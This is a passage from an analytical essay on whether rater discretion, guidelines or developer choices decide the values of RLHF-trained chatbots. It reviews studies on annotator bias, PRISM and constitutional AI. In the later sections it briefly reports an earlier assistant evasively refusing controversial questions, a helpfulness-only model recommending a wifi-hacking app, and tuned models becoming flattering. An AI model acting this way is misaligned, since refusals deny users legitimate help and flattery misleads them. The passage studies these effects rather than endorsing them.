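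A broad question can also come with tight rules. One project asked raters which summary was good, then specified coverage, coherence and even a preference for the present tense. So the question alone does not show how much discretion a rater has. Some developers also seem unsure how much discretion their raters have. Kirk and colleagues point to a paper that, on a single page, describes judging summaries as subjective and treats disagreement between raters as noise.

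Coyne thinks vague instructions produce data with no single meaning. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. In his view, a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, her own sense of the words or the standards of her community. He expects such instructions to produce a "fragmented hodgepodge" of judgments, and suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

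Suppose three raters compare a balanced reply about immigration with one that argues for restriction. The first picks the balanced reply because she assumes the company wants to avoid trouble. The second favours restriction and picks the reply that argues for it as the more truthful one. The third also favours restriction, but picks the balanced reply because she thinks most people would find it less offensive. The data will show a two-to-one preference for balance, which comes from two raters' guesses about what other people want rather than from company policy or the raters' own politics.

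A rater can use her discretion to guess what her employer wants, so evidence that raters have a lot of discretion doesn't by itself show that their opinions shape the model, though it is often taken that way. Coyne's diagnosis is a philosopher's reading of the instructions, and finding out how raters understood them would take interviews or an experiment.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

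In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure alignment discretion, the latitude a human or machine rater has in deciding which output is better. They took the idea from law, where judges have to use discretion when legal principles conflict or don't cover a case.

Their method needs a pair of replies and a list of principles. For each principle $c$, they record a score, $\text{Pref}_c$. It is 1 if the first reply fits the principle better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if the principle does not separate them. The scores for the whole list then put the pair into one of three classes:

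- **Consensus**: at least one principle favours a reply, and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict**: at least one principle favours each reply.
- **Indifference**: every principle scores 0.

The table applies three of the principles they used to the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The replies and scores are invented.

| First reply | Second reply | Be helpful | Balance both sides | Avoid racism and sexism | Class |
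|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out the arguments on each side | Says that immigrants are criminals by nature | 1 | 1 | 1 | Consensus |
| Sets out the arguments on each side | Recommends a policy, as the user asked, and explains it well | −1 | 1 | 0 | Conflict |
| Argues for stopping immigration | Argues equally well for continuing it | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifference |

A rater who follows the principles has nothing to decide with the first pair, but with the second she has to decide whether balance matters more than giving the user what he asked for. Buyl and colleagues consider this a legitimate use of discretion because her choice at least ranks one principle above another.

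The third pair is the most troublesome for the guidelines view. Both replies break the rule about balance equally, so the rule gives no reason to choose either. The rule is meant to keep raters' politics out of the data, but here the rater's opinion of immigration may be all that is left to decide the choice. Such pairs are probably uncommon in ordinary preference data, since Bhatia and colleagues found that the two replies usually take the same position. When they do, the lack of guidance is politically harmless, and the rater will choose on length or tone.

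Buyl and colleagues also measure how often a rater goes against a consensus. They call this discretion arbitrariness and define it, for a rater $a$ and a list of principles $C$, as

$$DA_C(a) = \Pr\big(\exists\, c \in C:\ \text{Pref}_a \times \text{Pref}_c = -1 \;\big|\; \text{consensus},\ \text{Pref}_a \neq 0\big)$$

$\text{Pref}_a$ is the rater's own choice, scored the same way as the principles. The product of the rater's score and a principle's score is −1 when the two favour different replies. If the principles agree on 100 pairs and the rater picks the other reply in 20 of them, her arbitrariness is 20 percent.

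The researchers applied these measures to two publicly available safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked the public what principles a chatbot should follow. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each pair on each principle.

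The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favored neither response. The published margin of error allows a rough guess at how many pairs in Anthropic's data fell into each of these two groups. If it is a standard error, it implies that the principles agreed in about 1,200 of the 2,354 pairs. They would then have settled about half the comparisons and given no guidance on about 30 percent.

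Where the principles did agree, human raters went against them in 28.9 percent of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF.

For the conflicts, Buyl and colleagues computed how often raters sided with one principle over another, which they call principle supremacy:

$$PS_{c > c'}(a) = \Pr\big(\text{Pref}_a \times \text{Pref}_c = 1 \;\big|\; \text{Pref}_c \times \text{Pref}_{c'} = -1,\ \text{Pref}_a \neq 0\big)$$

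If helpfulness and balance favored different replies in 50 pairs and the rater chose the more balanced reply in 35, the supremacy of balance over helpfulness would be 0.7. The researchers used the results for all the principles to calculate a priority for each one, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games. In Anthropic's data, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle won every time. Helpfulness, obedience to the user and free speech came near the bottom.

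### What the raters had been asked to do

Anthropic asked its crowdworkers which reply was more harmful. A worker who answered that question conscientiously would put cruelty above helpfulness in this data whatever she thought about free speech. So the ranking, which seems to show that the workers care more about racism than about free speech, may only reflect the question they were asked.

The same problem affects the arbitrariness figures. The raters never saw the 21 principles, so they could not have been disobeying them. A single principle is enough for a consensus, and it may have had nothing to do with the rater's task. Suppose a worker had to name the more harmful of two replies that were equally harmless, but one was more useful. "Be helpful" favours the useful reply and no other principle favours the other one, so the pair counts as a consensus. The worker had no reason to follow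 that consensus, and if she tossed a coin, Buyl and colleagues would record half of such choices as arbitrary.

Results from PKU-SafeRLHF support the view that how often raters disagree depends partly on the question they are asked, not only on who they are. Its raters judged separately which reply was more helpful and which was safer. They went against the consensus in 20.0 percent of cases when judging helpfulness and 14.0 percent when judging safety.

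The list of principles is also an unusual substitute for guidelines. Under one of the 21, the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and under another, it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. A developer would be unlikely to give raters both without explaining how to rank them. Some of the conflict therefore comes from the list itself, and a company's real instructions might leave fewer conflicts, or more cases of indifference.

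Using GPT-4o as the judge adds a further difficulty. In one exchange from Anthropic's data, a user remarks that some people will always be rich and others poor, and that this is how America works. The human rater preferred a reply saying that America has a problem with inequality of opportunity to one asking whether the user thought a social hierarchy was inevitable. GPT-4o scored five principles, including support for marginalized groups, as favouring the preferred reply, and one as favouring the other, the principle against acting as if giving official professional advice. Neither reply gives professional advice in any ordinary sense, but without that score the principles would have been in consensus rather than in conflict.

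Other models also apply the principles differently. When asked directly which reply was better, GPT-4o went against its own consensus less than 1 percent of the time. On Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against GPT-4o's consensus in 9.3 percent of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6 percent, even though both could decline to choose when neither reply was clearly better. The 28.9 percent for human raters therefore presumably includes some disagreement with GPT-4o rather than with the principles.

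Raters may also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical rater in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, often treated similar prompts differently. If most departures from a consensus are lapses of this kind, they have little to do with anyone's values and would do limited damage. If raters chose the reply that fits the principles 71.1 percent of the time and erred at random otherwise, the reward model would still give that reply an advantage of about 0.9. Errors that consistently favored one kind of reply would do more harm, but the arbitrariness measure does not show which kind the errors favor.

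Even if raters used their discretion consistently, it may have had little effect on the final models. Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on the human choices and compared the resulting order of priorities with the raters' own. On their measure of discrepancy, 0 percent means the same order and 100 percent means the reverse. In Anthropic's data, the two reward models scored 14.3 and 20.5 percent, so they had learned the raters' priorities fairly well. But when the researchers used them to train two chat models by RLHF, neither chat model moved closer to the raters' priorities. One went from 69.0 to 71.2 percent and the other from 39.1 to 43.9 percent.

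The test is too weak for this result to count strongly against the rater view. The chat models had to judge pairs of replies, and one of them went against the consensus in about two-thirds of cases, which is worse than guessing. A small model that can't do this task may still have learned to write the replies that raters liked.

A long list of sensible principles left many comparisons undecided, and nobody reading the finished dataset could tell how raters had chosen in those cases. That weakens any claim that a developer's stated principles are enough to explain its model's values, but it does not establish that the raters' politics explain the rest.

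### Guidelines that widen the gap between groups

Buyl and colleagues had no information about who the raters were, so they could not check whether discretion let social groups label differently. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*. They recruited 1,013 Americans in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. They randomly assigned each participant one of four guidelines adapted from earlier projects. Each participant then decided whether about ten sentences on human cloning or the minimum wage contained a claim or an argument. Each of the 600 sentences received 16 labels, one for every combination of group and guideline.

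| Guideline | What the rater looks for | Gap between liberals and conservatives | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opinionated, claim-like statement | Not significant | Not significant |
| 2 | A claim that clearly supports or opposes something on the topic | Significant | Significant |
| 3 | An argument with evidence or reasoning for or against | Significant | Significant |
| 4 | Evidence that clearly supports or opposes something on the topic | Significant | Significant |

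Under the last three guidelines, conservatives and men marked more sentences as claims or arguments than liberals and women did, and conservative men marked the most. The sentences were the same under every guideline, so the instructions seem to have determined how much the raters' backgrounds mattered.

Guideline 1 had the fewest requirements, yet it was the only one without a significant gap. This does not fit the expectation that more requirements leave less room for opinion. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that complexity does not explain the differences. A plausible explanation is that raters had to consider whether a sentence supported or opposed something under every guideline except the first, and people may find an argument about the minimum wage more convincing when they agree with it.

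Raters using Guideline 1 often disagreed with each other, but not along political or gender lines. A low agreement score, such as the 63 percent at Anthropic, is therefore poor evidence that a dataset contains the opinions of a particular group. High agreement is only slightly better evidence that it doesn't, because raters from one group can agree because they share a bias.

The experiment can't show which wording caused the gap, because the guidelines differed in several ways at once, including their examples and the labels they offered. Finding a significant gap under one guideline and a non-significant gap under another also doesn't show that the two guidelines differ significantly, which would need a separate test. The overall pattern is suggestive, but I would not rely on the contrast between any two rows.

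In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a definition more cleanly. They asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, they wrote three definitions that named different things to look for, each in a short and a long version. The long versions added explanation and examples without changing what raters were told to look for.

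What a definition covered affected ratings more than how long it was. Articles received an average rating of 3.77 when the definition of linguistic bias pointed to word choice and 2.97 when it pointed to demeaning labels. Longer definitions changed the average for linguistic bias by about a quarter of a point and had no detectable effect on the other three kinds. The raters' political orientation had almost no effect, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 0.10 points.

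This result is weaker evidence for the guidelines view than it first appears. A few words from the researchers moved the ratings, while the raters' politics had little effect on average. But the articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. If liberals found the right-wing articles more biased and conservatives found the left-wing ones more biased, the two effects could cancel in the average. The small effect of politics shows that neither side was harsher overall, but not that they were harsh on the same articles. For a chatbot's opinions on immigration, what matters is whether the two sides judged the same articles to be biased.

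Even raters who had the same definition agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.39. Alpha was 0.56 for political bias and 0.11 for gender bias. A definition can therefore change the average answer a lot while individual raters still disagree.

### Whether more rules would close the gap

A defender of the guidelines view could answer most of this evidence by pointing out that the guidelines were brief or left terms undefined. Anthropic chose not to define its terms, and Buyl and colleagues tested one-sentence principles. A developer that wants less discretion can write more detailed rules, and when Röttger and colleagues did so for hate speech, disagreement nearly vanished. Length had only a small effect in the media study, but its long definitions just elaborated on the same idea, whereas useful guidelines also include instructions for particular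 hard cases.

Buyl and colleagues expect that adding a principle can reduce indifference by breaking ties, but can also create conflicts with principles already on the list. Removing or narrowing a controversial principle reduces conflicts but increases indifference.

In the third pair of the immigration example, none of the three principles separated the reply for stopping immigration from the reply for continuing it. Suppose the developer adds another of the 21 principles, that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities. Most raters would probably think this favours continuing immigration, so the pair becomes a case of consensus. Then the developer adds the principle about the common good. A rater who believes that immigration lowers wages will find a conflict, while one who believes that it makes the country richer will find more consensus. Whether any discretion is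 left now depends on the rater's opinion of immigration, which the rules were supposed to make irrelevant.

The developer could rank the principles instead. If balance always took priority over helpfulness, the second pair would no longer be a problem, and Buyl and colleagues note that some recent training methods do give certain principles absolute priority. But if harmlessness always came first, a trivial gain in it would justify any loss of usefulness, and the model would refuse many reasonable requests. OpenAI's exception for answers that are *much* more helpful and only *slightly* less harmless avoids this, but the rater then has to judge what "much" and "slightly" mean.

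Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that no list of rules can remove the need for judgment. A general principle leaves open which facts of a case are relevant and how much weight the principle should carry against other principles. A further rule might settle that, but it would be general too, and someone would have to interpret it. On his account, each preference judgment is an act of interpretation, whether a person or a model makes it.

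I think Razeghi is right that rules need interpreters, but this does not by itself give raters the final say. He acknowledges that the judgment rules require can enter in several places, including the instructions, the rules for breaking ties and the way the developer combines ratings. The developer controls all of these, and can also answer raters' questions about edge cases, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did.

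Raters who have to interpret a rule may still interpret it the same way. Röttger and colleagues' raters had to interpret detailed guidelines, and they nearly always agreed. The rater pool matters only if people with different values read the same rule differently.

Developers can also influence that reading without adding rules. Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, cite an experiment in which workers gave less biased judgments after researchers made them aware of their possible biases or asked them to consider how other people might answer. In their own study, Pyatkin and colleagues asked workers how two neighbouring sentences were connected, either by having them insert a linking word or by having them write a question that one sentence answered. Each method pushed workers towards certain kinds of connection. A developer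 may similarly influence raters' judgments without intending to when it chooses whether they compare two replies or score each one separately.

It would also help if raters gave reasons for their choices, as courts must for rulings that later courts can follow or correct. Raters usually mark only the better reply. If they also recorded which principle decided their choice, a developer could at least see whether supporters and opponents of immigration were applying the rule about balance in the same way. Both groups could apply it sincerely and still choose different replies, because the rule leaves open which arguments to include and how much space to give each.

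## What changes when different people rate under the same instructions

Supporters and opponents of immigration may apply the same rule about balance differently, but this only matters if it changes the finished model. The most direct test is to give different groups of raters the same instructions, train a separate model on each group's ratings, and compare the models. If guidelines alone determine a model's values, the models should express the same values.

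Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, ran this experiment with liberal and conservative, female and male, and White and Black raters.

### The same definitions for every rater

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person read five prompts, each with a chatbot's response, and rated every response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings. Everyone read the same one-sentence definitions of these terms, in English or German. Emotional awareness, for example, meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions.

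All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" The responses came from an open model without safety training. For some responses, the researchers told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Raters therefore saw responses that expressed clearly different values, which seldom happens with ordinary preference data. If raters' opinions affect models at all, the effect had a good chance of appearing here.

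Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27 percent higher than liberals', and Black participants' were 44 percent higher than White participants'. If half of liberals agreed that a response was emotionally aware, a 27 percent increase in odds would mean that about 56 percent of otherwise similar conservatives agreed. Liberals and conservatives did not differ detectably on toxicity, and Germans and Americans did not differ detectably on any of the five qualities.

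For each comparison, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and used DPO to train one model on each set. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

| Raters compared | Quality they rated | Difference between the trained models | p-value |
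|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

GPT-4o-mini classified about five more responses per hundred as emotionally aware when liberals had supplied the ratings. Changing the raters had no detectable effect on toxicity in the models trained on emotional awareness, or on emotional awareness in the models trained on toxicity. The two qualities are related, though, because training models on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness also reduced toxicity by about 0.15. Changing the raters therefore had a narrower effect than the training itself.

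### Who rates and how the developer uses the ratings

Ali and colleagues also used their data to compare ways a developer could handle disagreement among raters. Training on every individual toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models. Averaging the ratings of each response reduced it by 0.229, and taking the majority rating reduced it by 0.158. Using only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039.

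The table puts these decisions next to the change of raters. Each figure is the gap in toxicity between two trained models.

| What changed | Gap in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or agree/disagree | 0.044 |
| All ratings or the majority rating | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

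The researchers conclude that disagreement between raters carries useful information, which majority voting discards. Their results partly support this, but the training sets also differed in size. Raters disagreed about some 85 percent of the responses, so the unanimous set contained perhaps 260 of 1,761. With about three raters per response and five options, majority voting often produced no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. That may be why it did hardly better than picking one rater's answer (a reduction of 0.146). Averaging also gave one label per response but did much better, so the amount of data can't fully explain the results.

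Each of these decisions changed toxicity more than replacing female raters with male ones did, though the choice of scale did so only barely. This supports the view that the developer has more influence than the raters, but the comparison is not quite fair. Nearly all raters would agree that threats and insults are toxic. The developer's decisions mostly determine how strongly a model learns this shared standard, while changing the raters changes the standard itself. If a model learns the standard too weakly, the developer can add more data, but more data from the same raters would only reinforce whatever they have in common.

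### Why the experiment needs two random halves

Models trained on two groups' ratings would differ somewhat even if the groups had identical values, because no two sets of ratings are the same. Researchers can measure this background difference by randomly splitting one group, such as the female raters, and training a model on each half. Ali and colleagues do not report such a control.

Suppose models trained on two random halves of the women typically differed in toxicity by 0.03. The gap of 0.035 between women and men would then mean almost nothing. If the random halves typically differed by 0.005, the same gap would be convincing evidence that gender mattered. (Both figures are invented.)

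There are two reasons to expect a sizeable background difference in this study. Each participant rated five responses drawn at random, so liberals and conservatives mostly judged different responses. A difference between their models could therefore come from the responses instead of the raters. The training sets were also small. The study had 138 Black participants, so the comparison with White raters used at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness from each group.

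Members of the same group also often disagreed. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. The lower the agreement, the more a small sample's ratings depend on which group members it includes.

Repeating the training on seven models does not rule out the effect of a chance difference between the two sets of ratings, because all seven learned from the same two sets and would all be affected. The p-values account for variation within and between the models, but not for which people and responses ended up in each set.

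*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the kind of check missing here. Before comparing ways of helping raters judge answers, the researchers had the same raters label three similar datasets and trained a reward model on each. The three models differed by up to 0.6 points. In the experiment itself, ratings made with no extra help improved the reward model by 0.4 points, and ratings made with guidelines and other information about each task improved it by 1.1. The check showed that this 0.7-point gap is only slightly larger than the background difference.

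### A puzzling result for emotional awareness

Conservatives rated emotional awareness higher than liberals did, yet the models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher on it. The same reversal occurred with Black and White raters. This can happen because DPO uses only which of two responses raters preferred. If conservatives had given every response an extra point, the order of the responses would have stayed the same, and so would the training. A group's average ratings are therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from that group.

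The scoring may also have contributed. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness much as liberals would, models trained on liberals' ratings would score higher for that reason alone. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85 percent of the time, but this doesn't show whether conservatives would have agreed as often. A scorer with a liberal bias could have determined which model came out ahead, though only if the models already differed.

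A larger limitation is that the experiment did not measure political positions. A model could become more attentive to users' feelings without changing its answers about immigration or abortion. The definitions were also very short and left the raters a lot of discretion. Röttger and colleagues nearly eliminated disagreement about hate speech in their experiment by using detailed rules, and equally detailed rules might have narrowed the gaps here.

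### Other experiments with separate pools

An older experiment avoided the problem of groups judging different material. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of Americans rate the same 25,500 news comments under the same instructions. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third was neither. Candidates had to pass a test, but it left out ambiguous examples about African American or LGBTQ people, so it did not select raters for their opinions on the comments that mattered most.

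The pools were about equally strict overall. The third pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 4 percent lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not detectably different from the African American pool's. But the pools often disagreed on individual comments, with the third pool sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient. On about 12 percent of comments, the third pool's average differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. Of these comments, 71 percent mentioned one of the groups, compared with about 50 percent of the comments on which the pools agreed.

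But each average came from only five people. If individual ratings of a comment typically have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two random panels of five would differ by a point or more about 11 percent of the time. Chance could therefore explain much of the disagreement, and Goyal and colleagues do not report comparing random panels.

They then trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings. The table shows how often each classifier would score a toxic comment above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

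| Test | LGBTQ pool | African American pool | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, sentences written to test hate speech detectors | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.746 |
| News comments | 0.869 | 0.914 | 0.903 |

The classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's ratings was the best on one test and the worst on the other. The pools' ranking therefore depends on who labelled the test, so choosing a test also means choosing whose judgment counts as correct. These results are for classifiers, not chatbots, but reward models also learn to score text from people's judgments, so they could show similar differences.

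Two newer studies use PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with chatbots, rated the replies and described their backgrounds. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a representative pool of raters produces a model closer to the public's values. They drew a panel of 145 raters by lottery, as is done for citizens' assemblies, with quotas that matched American adults on seven attributes, including religion, education and age. They then trained Llama base models with DPO on ratings from the panel, from nearly all PRISM participants, or from 230 participants in PRISM's representative American sample.

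The researchers compared the models using a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed that clause. Among the largest models, the panel-trained model beat the model trained on the full pool 61.8 percent of the time and the model trained on the American sample 57.6 percent of the time.

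Another test by Sana and colleagues suggests that representative raters make much less difference than these results seem to show. They kept all the raters and weighted each one by their chance of being drawn for a panel, which on average gives every kind of person the same influence as the lottery does. The resulting model beat the one trained on the unweighted pool only 52.0 percent of the time. Even that small advantage may be partly because the weighting also stopped people who had rated many replies from counting more than others.

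Most of the panel's larger advantage must therefore have some other cause, perhaps the particular 145 people drawn or the way the model learned from them. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model saw each preference pair about 20 times, compared with twice for the full pool. When the researchers shortened the panel model's training, its lead shrank a little. They report no results for 145 raters drawn purely at random, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The panel's model also beat the one trained on the American sample at following an American constitution, which is strange because only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States.

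In the other PRISM study, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models on ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from a public reward model that predicted the choices of raters in these countries 58.6 percent of the time on average. After training on each country's own ratings, the average rose to 62.1 percent, although accuracy fell for South Africa.

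The researchers did not compare these models with models trained on the same number of ratings from other countries, so some of the gain could come from learning about PRISM's short chat replies rather than Chilean or Israeli preferences. Retraining also left most of the models' original choices unchanged. Where a country's raters had disagreed with the public reward model, the retrained models matched the raters' choices only 27 percent of the time.

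When Oh and colleagues trained only on the choices where a country's raters disagreed with the public model, accuracy fell to 46.9 percent, which is worse than guessing. If those disagreements had all reflected a national point of view, the model should have done well on the disputed choices. It got 63 percent of them right, but it did worse on the larger number of choices where the raters and the public model agreed. Evidently, much of what a reward model needs to learn from a country's raters is what they share with everyone else.

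### Groups or individuals

Most of these experiments sort raters by demographics or nationality, which may be the wrong way to look for differences in values. In the work by Orlikowski and colleagues described earlier, giving the model a number that identified each rater improved predictions far more than giving it demographics, because the model could learn from that person's other ratings. The number also helped the model predict how ratings would spread on texts that divided people. These results are relevant here because the model was Llama 3 with the same kind of scoring layer that many reward models have.

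If individuals differ so much, a model trained on one person's ratings should suit that person much better than one trained on everyone's. To test this in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. Each talked with four versions of Llama without knowing which was which: the standard model, one with a description of the participant in its prompt, one trained on all the PRISM ratings together, and one trained to adapt to each participant's own past ratings.

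Participants preferred both versions trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personal version was only marginally better than the pooled one, even though some of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. People's shared preferences therefore seem to matter more than their individual ones when they choose between chatbots. Some of these shared preferences are not about values, since training also made the models wordier, more flattering and more relationship-seeking. The personal version also had only around 45 ratings per person to learn from.

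The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Some people habitually give higher ratings than others, so knowing who the rater is helps predict a score from 1 to 5. This habit cancels out when the same person compares two replies, but differences in what people value would not. Some of the individual differences that Orlikowski and colleagues found may be rating habits, which would have no effect on preference optimization.

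The mix of raters could matter even if demographics are only weakly linked to individual ratings. Suppose conservatives chose one of two replies 56 percent of the time and liberals 50 percent, which is about the gap that Ali and colleagues found for emotional awareness. Knowing a rater's politics would barely help predict their choice. But preference optimization can amplify a small majority, as in the earlier 60 percent example. With the same settings, a model trained only on conservatives' choices would give that reply 92 percent of the time. In the experiment that looked most directly for group differences, the gaps between trained models were much smaller, so such amplification is possible but did not show up there.

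Sorting raters by their attitudes to the subject they are judging may be more promising. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study of sexism and misogyny in which such attitudes appeared to matter more than demographics. For a chatbot's answers on immigration, researchers could first ask raters whether they want more or less immigration, then train separate models on the two groups' ratings of the same replies. A liberal and a conservative who both want less immigration would be in the same group, whereas a split by party or ideology would separate them.

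## What AI feedback and written constitutions reveal

A developer can have a model judge the answers instead of replacing one group of raters with another. If the resulting chatbot has the same leanings as one trained on people's judgments, people weren't needed to produce those leanings. They may still have influenced the chatbot trained on their judgments, because two causes can each be enough to produce the same effect.

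AI feedback also allows a cleaner test of the guidelines view. A model can judge the same answers under two sets of rules with no memory of the first, so only the rules change. Human raters who have learned one set may keep applying it after the developer gives them another, and a new group of raters may hold different opinions.

### How constitutional AI works

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced a way to train an assistant to avoid harm without asking people which answers are harmful. The Anthropic researchers wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, which they describe as chosen ad hoc for research. They started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests.

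In the first stage, the researchers gave this assistant prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then told the assistant to criticise its reply, and it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Told to rewrite the reply, it advised against hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful ones.

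In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt. A feedback model read the conversation, the replies (labelled A and B) and one randomly drawn principle. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next piece of text, and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one:

$$t_A = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

The number $t_A$ replaced a rater's choice in the preference data. A reward model was trained on about 183,000 of these AI judgments of harmlessness and about 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF.

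Because each judgment uses one randomly chosen principle, changing the list of principles can shift the results much as changing a pool of raters would, even though the same model makes every judgment. In an invented example, the feedback model compares a balanced reply about immigration with one that argues for restriction. Under 12 of the 16 principles it gives the balanced reply a probability of 0.9, and under the other four it gives 0.3. Over many similar pairs the average is 0.75, and the reward model learns to score the balanced reply about 1.1 higher. If the developer replaced six of the 12 principles with ones like the other four, the average would fall to about 0.53 and the difference in score to about 0.1.

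In a variant of the method, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and it then gave nearly every choice a probability close to 0 or 100 percent. Training on those judgments led to more extreme replies, so the researchers limited the recorded probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. Under this limit, even a completely certain judgment counts for no more than a 60 to 40 split among human raters, or a reward advantage of about 0.4. The strength of the preferences therefore depended partly on a technical setting that does not appear in the constitution.

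Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human ratings of harm. The new models were also almost never evasive, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused to discuss controversial questions. Bai and colleagues blame those refusals on the earlier assistant's crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies. But those workers had loose instructions and had to pick the more harmful reply, which may also have encouraged evasion. The new method replaced both the workers and their instructions, so the comparison can't show which had made the earlier assistant evasive.

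With too much training, the new models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies. Presumably no principle called for these phrases. After some principles were rewritten to discourage overreaction, the replies seemed to improve, though the researchers judged this only informally.

### What people still contributed

Bai and colleagues measured helpfulness and harm, not opinions on issues such as immigration or abortion. The closest evidence on opinions comes from Ryan and colleagues, who found that three models tuned on GPT-4's judgments shifted towards Western views, much as a model tuned on human ratings did. Even if someone measured the political opinions of a model trained with constitutional AI, the result would be hard to interpret because people contributed to almost every part of the method.

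| Part of the method | What people contributed |
|---|---|
| Principles | Researchers wrote all 16 |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | Crowdworkers wrote about 42,000, and a model generated the rest |
| Critiques and revisions | They came from an assistant trained on human ratings of helpfulness |
| AI judgments, main version | They came from a base model trained on people's text, which also saw prepared examples of the task |
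| AI judgments, reasoning variant | They came from the assistant trained on human ratings of helpfulness |
| Judgments of helpfulness | Crowdworkers made about 135,000 comparisons |

The last row matters most for political opinions. A developer would more naturally put a polite question about immigration policy in the helpfulness data, which people still judged, because the question is not an attempt to provoke harm. A rater who finds a reply clearer because she agrees with it can therefore influence the model, even if no person rates harm.

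If the feedback model was a base model, no raters had shaped it, and any leaning in its judgments would have to come from the pretraining text, the principles or the examples. If it was the helpful assistant, the leaning could also come from the raters whose feedback had trained that assistant. Current developers who use a finished chatbot as the judge can't rule out the influence of its earlier raters either, and demonstrations copied from other models add to the problem.

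### The same training with two constitutions

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used constitutional AI to change the rules while keeping everything else fixed. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, began the project by asking the American public to help write the rules.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, excluding people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, chosen to represent a range of perspectives. These are probably the 21 principles that Buyl and colleagues later used to measure discretion, since the number and several of the wordings match. If so, it is unsurprising that those principles often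 conflicted, because they were examples to vote on and not the constitution the vote produced.

After moderation, 275 statements remained. An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then ranked every statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, the product of the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

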